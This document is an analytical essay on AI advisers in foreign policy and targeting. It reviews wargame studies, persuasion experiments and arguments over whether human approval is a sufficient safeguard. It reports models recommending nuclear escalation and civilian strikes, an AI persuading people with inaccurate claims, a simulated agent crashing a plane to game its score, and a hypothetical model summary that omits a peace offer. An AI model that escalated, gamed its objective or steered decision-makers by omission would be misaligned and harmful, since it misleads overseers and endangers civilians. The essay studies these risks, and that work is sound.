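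Two studies from 2025 found large differences between models that companies have since replaced. In one, a foreign-policy benchmark, Jensen and colleagues had seven models choose between courses of action in 400 expert-written scenarios. They swapped the countries' names to turn these scenarios into 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

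Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts to see whether models would respect the law on targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to strike civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. If models differ this much, the official who buys the software influences the advice, possibly without the minister knowing that there was a choice of model.

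Deadlines also seem to affect escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the game's random accidents turned extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

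These results are a concern for anyone who would consult a model during an ultimatum. Still, only 12 of the games had deadlines, and those games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A player who is about to lose a game for good also has less reason to concede than a government that must live with its neighbour afterwards.

The newest large test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), in which CSIS and Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios. Scale AI also builds planning software for the Pentagon. Each model answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses in total. On the escalation questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

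The models' answers often changed between runs. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asks once sees a single reasoned answer and can't tell that another run might have produced a different recommendation. Consistent answers aren't necessarily good advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

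The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of responses) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

The arms-control questions allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up, the researchers reran a sample with "None of the above" as a third option. The models picked it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed cooperating on conditions. This may be the most useful result for diplomats, because conditions are a large part of what they negotiate. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look less cooperative than it would be in a real negotiation.

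### From the game to an advised leader

None of these six tests gave a model's recommendation to a person and recorded what the person did. Rivera and colleagues distinguish between a model that advises and one that acts alone, and they tested only models acting alone. They consider advice safer because a human oversees it, but warn that leaders could start carrying out a model's proposals with little thought.

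How often a model escalates when it acts alone in a wargame doesn't show whether its advice would make a leader more or less likely to escalate. The model's choice takes effect in the game, but a leader can reject its advice, change it or ask someone else, and she knows things about her allies and voters that are not in the prompt. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 of 100 crises, and the leader accepts one in ten of those recommendations, so she makes two threats on its advice. The model has reduced the danger if she would have made five threats without it and its calmer recommendations dissuaded her from making them, but it has increased the danger if she would have made none.

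*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, compares eight models with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This comparison can show whether a model acts like past governments, but not how a leader would use its advice. A better experiment would give the same crisis to teams of serving officials and randomly assign each team a software adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. Kahn and colleagues did something similar with cadets and pictures of aircraft, but every picture had a right answer. In a crisis exercise, the researchers would also need to count the options that no team considered.

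### Whether an adviser can steer the person who decides

The best evidence that software can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human who, in most cases, was trying to persuade them. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare.

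Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised people's agreement with a British policy proposal by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while the debaters raised it by about 8. In the experiment on charitable giving, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. People were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

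When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, but it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. A ministry that limits its software to one-page briefs might therefore reduce the software's influence, but the briefs could still sway officials as much as a champion debater would.

The effect on a minister would probably be smaller. The participants were paid volunteers who bore no responsibility for the policies and were not told whether their partner was human. A minister knows the subject, knows where the text came from and hears from people who disagree. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, though it did not disappear. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which a ministry would not normally do, although an official who asks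 for "the strongest case for option two" is giving a similar instruction.

The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But this helps little in a crisis, when the minister has to decide the same afternoon.

The experiments measured the effects of arguments. Software can also influence a minister's decision by leaving out an option, without giving her an argument she could resist.

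### Three options and a two-hour deadline

Suppose that at 16:00 a neighbouring state demands that a country withdraw its coastguard ships from disputed waters by 18:00, or the neighbour's navy will board them. The foreign minister's staff give 40 cables to the ministry's language model. Within five minutes it produces a one-page summary and three options: refuse and send a frigate, refuse and threaten to close a port that both countries use, or withdraw. The model ranks the port threat first. The minister reads the page twice, softens a sentence and signs the reply at 16:20.

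A human with full legal authority made the decision and had 100 minutes left to change it. But the summary omitted a line from her embassy reporting that an official in the rival's foreign ministry had hinted that both sides might pull back at the same time. None of the three options mentioned this hint or included asking for another day. The model based all three on one reading of the situation, so she couldn't have found the omission by comparing them.

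Somebody has to read the original cables. At four minutes each, reading all 40 would take one person 160 minutes, longer than the ultimatum lasts. Two officials with 25 minutes each can read about 12. If the hint is equally likely to be in any of the 40, they have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. They can improve their odds by starting with the latest cables from the embassy in the rival capital and then reading a few that the summary doesn't cite.

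| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 16:00–16:30 | Two officials read about a dozen cables and write their own options before they see the model's. The ambassador asks the rival ministry whether the deadline can move. |
| 16:30–16:50 | The officials compare the two sets of options and check the differences against the cables. A colleague runs the model several more times. |
| 16:50–17:05 | A lawyer marks every sentence in the draft replies that commits the state to something. |
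| 17:05–17:30 | The minister hears the options from people who disagree about them, including at least one the model did not produce, and decides. |
| 17:30–17:50 | Staff inform allies, then translate and send the reply. |
| 17:50–18:00 | Spare time. |

The ambassador's call may be the most valuable step, because it can uncover the offer even if both officials miss it. Running the model again takes little effort but is less useful. The minister learns that the ranking is unreliable if the model's first choice keeps changing, but even if that choice stays the same, the model may have missed the same line in every run.

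This procedure uses almost all the time available, and an enemy could use those two hours to prepare. Most of the procedure would be impossible with a ten-minute deadline, so the ministry could keep a holding reply that a lawyer has approved in advance and that asks for more time without conceding anything. It could also rehearse the full procedure by removing a known offer from a summary and checking whether anyone notices the omission, much as testers plant errors for a targeting crew.

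If the minister still decides to threaten to close the port, the file should show that she knew about the hint, considered a joint withdrawal, and gave a reason for rejecting it.

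## Whether a human final decision is a sufficient safeguard

The minister who learns of the hint, weighs it and still threatens to close the port has made the decision herself. An operator who approves a strike on a named man after 20 seconds has also made a final decision, and a rule that requires only human approval treats the two alike. Such a rule is sufficient if, with no other safeguard in place, the people who approve would keep the machine's errors to a tolerable level and somebody could fairly answer for the errors that got through.

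### The case for relying on a person

People notice things that software was not built to consider. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a driver who steers around a kangaroo at night although she has never seen one before. Algorithms often fail when the task or the surroundings change slightly, and they can also meet their goal in a way nobody intended. One trained on a flight simulator learned to crash the plane immediately because this gave it an error-free score.

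A person can also decline to do something the rules permit. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recalls that when he was a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six circled his team's position with some goats, and the soldiers realised she was scouting for the Taliban. Scouting arguably made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A machine that applied only the law of targeting might have fired.

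There is some evidence that human reviewers in ordinary work correct software's errors by rejecting its recommendations. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a predictive program to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. Green (2021), otherwise one of the strongest critics of such oversight, gives this example in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

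After a decision, investigators can ask the person who approved it why she did so. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that people may invent their reasons afterwards, but an investigator can compare those reasons with the logs and with what her colleagues remember.

The public also seems to want a person involved. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the uses became more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey measured what people will accept, not what works, and Jungherr and colleagues write that it isn't enough for a human to be formally in the loop.

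The argument that a human final decision is sufficient is most persuasive when the reviewer has independent evidence, enough time and the power to refuse. Under those conditions, human approval could be enough for a single planned strike. But a government can secure them only through staffing, software design and testing, which go far beyond a rule requiring approval. Even American policy, which resists any fixed standard of control, doesn't rely on the final decision alone. The Lieber Institute article on the American position describes human judgment as the final safeguard, supported by rules of engagement, planning before the mission and reviews after incidents.

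### Whether approval makes bad software acceptable

Green examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents on the use of algorithms in fields such as policing, sentencing and welfare. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, others leave the final choice to an official, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, so the requirements do harm by making flawed software seem safe to use and by letting the agency that bought it blame the employee who used it.

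His clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If it returned 100 matches and detectives rejected 90 per cent of the 96 wrong ones, they would still pursue about ten wrong people along with the four right ones. Nobody would have bought such a system to make arrests by itself, but the expectation that a detective would check its matches made it seem usable.

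Green's argument has a gap, because reading policies can't show what governments would have done without them. Some might have rejected the software, while others might have used it without any check. Armies under pressure to strike more targets seem more likely to use it unchecked. Green also doesn't want to remove the human. He calls it an open question how far better training and design could improve oversight, and names some remedies that a targeting cell could test, such as having people make their own judgment before they see the software's answer.

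He still doubts that these remedies could be enough. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't fix some systems, because they are objectionable when they work as intended. If a government decides that every employee of an enemy ministry is a target, a reviewer who catches every mistaken identity only helps it carry out that policy more efficiently.

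The objection is therefore strong when officials say that a human is always in the loop but give no error rates. It is weaker when someone has measured how often human approvers catch the software's errors, and the organisation is willing to withdraw the software if they catch too few.

### Blaming the nearest operator

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

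In 1979 the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank. They inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

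The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had misclassified the woman and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that the driver might face charges and that Uber was probably not at fault. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

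One answer to Elish is that these operators did make mistakes. A safety driver who isn't watching the road is partly responsible for what the car hits, and blaming only the designers would be as one-sided as the headlines. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and newspapers and lawsuits blamed the software and its maker.

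Her comparison suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when they had some information but not enough. An officer who has approved a strike on the wrong house fits that description. However, armed forces often blame nobody. The Pentagon disciplined no one after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, or after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. People approved both attacks, so naming an approver doesn't ensure that anyone will be held responsible for the result.

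Two proposals would match blame to control more closely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that many failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements are outside the human's control, and recommends that the law take account of what each arrangement allows the person to do. *Humans Outside the Loop* would move civil liability from the person in the loop to the people who build the product, who often use contracts to limit their liability. The second proposal would be difficult to apply to weapons. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it followed reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and warned of the dangers it knew about.

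### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Neither the programmers nor the officer who launched it controlled that choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts independently of his commander but is too young to be responsible for what he does. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

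Sparrow agrees that requiring a person to approve each attack would close this gap for some time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and enemies learn to cut the links between weapons and their operators. He adds that a form of the problem remains even while people decide. If a computer wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile on a pilot's display and the pilot shoots it down, it is hard to say whether the pilot is responsible.

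Other philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap without abandoning autonomous weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility, and that investigators can place the actions of autonomous weapons within it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", under which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machines do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) defends holding programmers responsible, on the grounds that they control when and how a weapon learns and can predict its behaviour in general.

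The blank cheque is the most useful of these ideas for a drafter. A general who had accepted responsibility in advance would have a strong reason to ask for test results. Her consent also weakens Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to punish a commander for a machine's choice. But a criminal court normally requires intent or knowledge, and consent can't substitute for either, so she might have to be dismissed instead of imprisoned. Schulzke's proposal to share responsibility along the chain of command helps only if the people in it had enough knowledge and power to justify their shares.

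Current targeting software is much simpler than Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, but an operator who approves a strike with no means of checking the target raises the same problem of who is responsible. If her superiors punish her, she takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If they excuse her and everyone before her in the chain, no one is held responsible for the death. The solution is to give her the means to check the target, or to hold whoever denied her those means responsible for the attack.

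### A human without a defined role

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers add humans to automated decisions carelessly. They disagree among themselves about how good machines are, and take no position on which decisions people should delegate. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines in air traffic control, and what machines do better than people. Engineers nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Legislators who think this way assume that pairing a flexible human with a consistent machine will combine their strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this a trap, because the pairing creates problems that neither has alone. For example, a pilot who rarely flies by hand loses the skill she will need when the autopilot disengages.

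"Humans in the Loop," by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles a human might have. Some resemble the three that Amoroso and Tamburrini name. In others, the person keeps the system working in an emergency, gives reasons for its decisions, or slows things down. A rule that only requires human approval doesn't specify which role the person has, yet the roles need different people and equipment. Someone meant to slow an attack needs the authority to delay it but might not need technical knowledge, while someone meant to correct errors needs evidence the software didn't supply.

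A government might reply that a general rule has to be vague, because a ship's air defences and a strike on a house need different kinds of human involvement, and that commanders can fill in the details. This is reasonable if someone writes those details down. The rule could require each unit to state what its approver is meant to do and how it has checked that she can do it.

Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating people and machines as a single system, and they cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where this has had some success. They also warn that other laws can undermine the human's role. Some legal scholars expect that once medical software becomes good enough, following it will become the standard of care, and a doctor who departs from it and harms a patient will be liable. A targeting officer could face the same pressure if a launcher she declined to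 strike is later used to kill soldiers from her own side. She would still formally have the power to refuse, but using it would be risky for her.

### When waiting for a person does harm

These critics all worry that the human does too little, but others think that in some tasks the human is the problem. EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022) quotes the law professor Woods, who cites considerable evidence that keeping people in the loop can remove the benefits of automation and sometimes makes things worse. Crootof and colleagues know of no law that forbids human intervention, but they cite one scholar, Orly Lobel, who would prohibit it where it would introduce error and bias.

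Missile defence is the best example of how requiring a person to approve each shot can leave too little time to respond. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile skimming the waves 30 km away, flying at 1 km per second, so it will hit in 30 seconds. If the defences need 20 seconds to launch an interceptor and reach the missile, the crew has 10 seconds to recognise the threat and approve the shot. If they take 15, the missile will hit the ship before the interceptor can reach it.

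The danger also exists at slower speeds. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The ship had a gun that could fire at incoming missiles automatically, but it was on standby. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes fired while its captain believed there was still time to stop an attack, and killed 290 people in an airliner. A rule that favoured waiting would have made the Vincennes disaster less likely, but would not have reduced the risk to the Stark.

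A captain who authorises the defences in advance can partly avoid this choice by defining the targets narrowly. A rule that let the gun fire by itself only at objects flying just above the sea towards the ship would have excluded the airliner, which was thousands of feet up, though the crew would still have to keep friendly helicopters away. A strike on a house can't be limited in this way, because no measurement as simple as height or direction shows who is inside.

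Unreliable communications also make the effect of requiring human approval vary from case to case. Hepworth and colleagues point out that military radio links often have low capacity, long delays and intermittent signals. When the link fails, a weapon that must wait for approval can't fire, which protects the people near its target but endangers any soldiers who were counting on it. Sparrow expects that as soon as one country fields weapons that don't need a link, every other country will have a powerful incentive to follow. This is a strong argument that a country that shows restraint alone will be at a disadvantage, but it isn't evidence that the weapons would be safe. A rule that binds all sides would reduce that disadvantage.

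### The argument that machines could be more restrained

Fatigue and anger also affect human decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of American juvenile court judges, who gave longer sentences on average in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. Soldiers at war have much stronger reasons to be angry. In a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, about 10 per cent admitted to unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

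Ronald Arkin uses that survey to support his view that machines might eventually do better. A robot feels no anger, and because it doesn't have to protect its own life, it can hold fire until it is sure, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It also wouldn't bend the evidence to fit its expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes probably did. Arkin has designed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any attack that breaks the rules its designers have coded. He doesn't claim that today's machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they are.

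The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that robots can't reliably tell civilians from fighters. This objection is weaker now that image recognition has improved a great deal, but it still applies when the difference is one of intention, as with a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals. Arkin's critics also point out that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Pity may have influenced the decision not to shoot the girl with the goats as much as any rule did.

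Taking the decision to fire away from soldiers would not fully remove anger from it, because the commanders and politicians who set the machine's rules can be angry too. If they loosen the threshold for using force after an atrocity, the machine will apply the new setting exactly. Soldiers sometimes refuse or report such orders, and a force of machines that carry out every order would lose that check.

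Arkin's governor could also work alongside a human, however. An army could require a person to approve each attack and let the governor block any approved attack that targets a listed hospital, for example, or whose estimated civilian deaths exceed the limit. Each would be a check on the other's mistakes, including those a person makes when tired or furious. Using both would mistakenly block more lawful attacks than using either alone. An army that used both would also be accepting that a human decision isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself.

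### The effect of volume

An approval rule applies to one recommendation at a time, so it doesn't limit the total number of errors. Suppose an army replaces an old targeting program with a better and much faster one. Its reviewers caught half of the old program's errors, but they catch only a fifth of the new one's because they have ten times as many recommendations to check and have come to trust the software.

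| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Wrong ones that reviewers catch | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong ones that pass | 5 | 40 |
| Passed errors as a share of all recommendations | 5% | 4% |

A supporter of the new program can point to the last row, where any single recommendation is now less likely to end in a wrongful strike, even though the reviewers have become worse. If the army was going to attack 1,000 targets anyway, the old arrangement would have produced 50 wrongful strikes at its 5 per cent rate, and the new one produces 40. The new program also finds 950 correct targets where the old one found 90, which might shorten the war.

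A critic can point to the row above and object that 40 wrongful strikes are eight times as many as five, and that the improved percentage does not help the people hit. If the army attacks 1,000 targets only because the software has found them, the fair comparison is between those totals. To keep the total at five, the reviewers would have to catch 45 of the 50 errors, or 90 per cent, with less time for each target.

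The two sides partly disagree about what the army would have done without the software. In Gaza and Iran, commanders seem to have used faster targeting at least partly to carry out more strikes. Neither of the last two rows shows whether the whole campaign was justified.

Human review also contributes little in the new arrangement. The old program alone would have had an error rate of 10 per cent, which its reviewers reduced to 5. The new program alone would have a rate of 5 per cent, which its reviewers reduce to 4. The fall in the final error rate from 5 to 4 per cent therefore depends entirely on better software, not on careful human oversight, because reviewers now remove only one error per hundred recommendations instead of five.

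The reviewers are still valuable because catching ten wrongful strikes spares the people in ten houses. But an army that reported only its error rate, or only its approval rule, would hide the increase from 5 to 40.

### Safeguards besides approval

The other safeguards that governments and researchers have proposed act at different times, and most can work even if the person approving is tired, rushed or misinformed.

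| Safeguard | What it covers that approval does not | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some targets | Attacks that would be unacceptable even if the software and the reviewer were both careful | Targets that someone has misidentified as permitted ones |
| Limits on area and duration | What a weapon does after launch, when nobody is approving anything | A wrong target inside the limits, or a strike on coordinates that people chose |
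| Testing | How often the software errs and how often reviewers notice, before lives depend on it | Failures the testers did not imagine, and changes after the test |
| Command responsibility | Superiors who set the threshold, the staffing and the pace | Harm that resulted from honest ignorance all along the chain |
| Outside investigation | Errors that the armed force missed or would rather not admit | The first attack, which has already happened |

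**Bans on targets.** A ban on attacking certain targets takes the decision away from everyone in the chain of command. Under the Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons from attacking people, no operator would have to judge in seconds whether such a weapon had found a fighter or a shepherd. Decision-support programs, which recommend strikes, would need a separate rule. Suppose 30 of the new program's 50 errors were among 200 recommendations to strike houses. If the commander sent all houses to a slower process run by analysts, the program would make 800 recommendations with 20 errors. Reviewers who still caught only a fifth of the errors would miss 16 instead of 40. The slower process would also make mistakes, but it would handle far fewer cases.

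**Limits on area and duration.** A commander approves an attack based on what they know at launch. Limiting where and how long the weapon can operate restricts how much can change before it strikes, and capping the number of attacks restricts how often one misunderstanding can be repeated. In decision support, a cap on reviews per shift has a similar effect.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. It would then have to show that the software is reliable and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. Without this evidence, the agency could not use the software. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on lay people, repeating them with the staff who will use the system, and monitoring the system once it is in use. He also wants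 the public to review and approve each justification. An army can't publish details that would reveal how to fool its targeting program, so a parliamentary committee with access to secrets would probably have to review and approve the justification instead. The committee could at least publish whether a test took place and whether the software passed.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander who knew, or should have known, that her forces were committing war crimes and who failed to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard makes it harder for her to avoid liability by not asking questions. But the doctrine is difficult to apply when an operator relies on software, because it normally requires a crime by a subordinate. An operator who honestly believed what the screen showed may have committed no crime, in which case the commander would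 normally not be liable under the doctrine either. A court martial can, however, convict an American officer of neglecting a duty even if no war crime took place, so prosecutors could enforce a written duty to test reviewers or cap their workload. Crootof has separately argued that states should pay for the harm their autonomous weapons cause, under what she calls "war torts", which would compensate families without anyone being found guilty.

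An armed force that investigates its own strike decides which questions to ask. After the Uber crash, federal transport investigators documented the software failures while local police focused on the driver. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike was likewise able to reach conclusions about verification that Washington had not publicly accepted. Outsiders usually cannot demand classified logs, so they may have to infer what happened from satellite images and witnesses. A government that wants its approvals believed could agree in advance which records an independent inspector may see, and lock those records as soon as someone reports civilian deaths.
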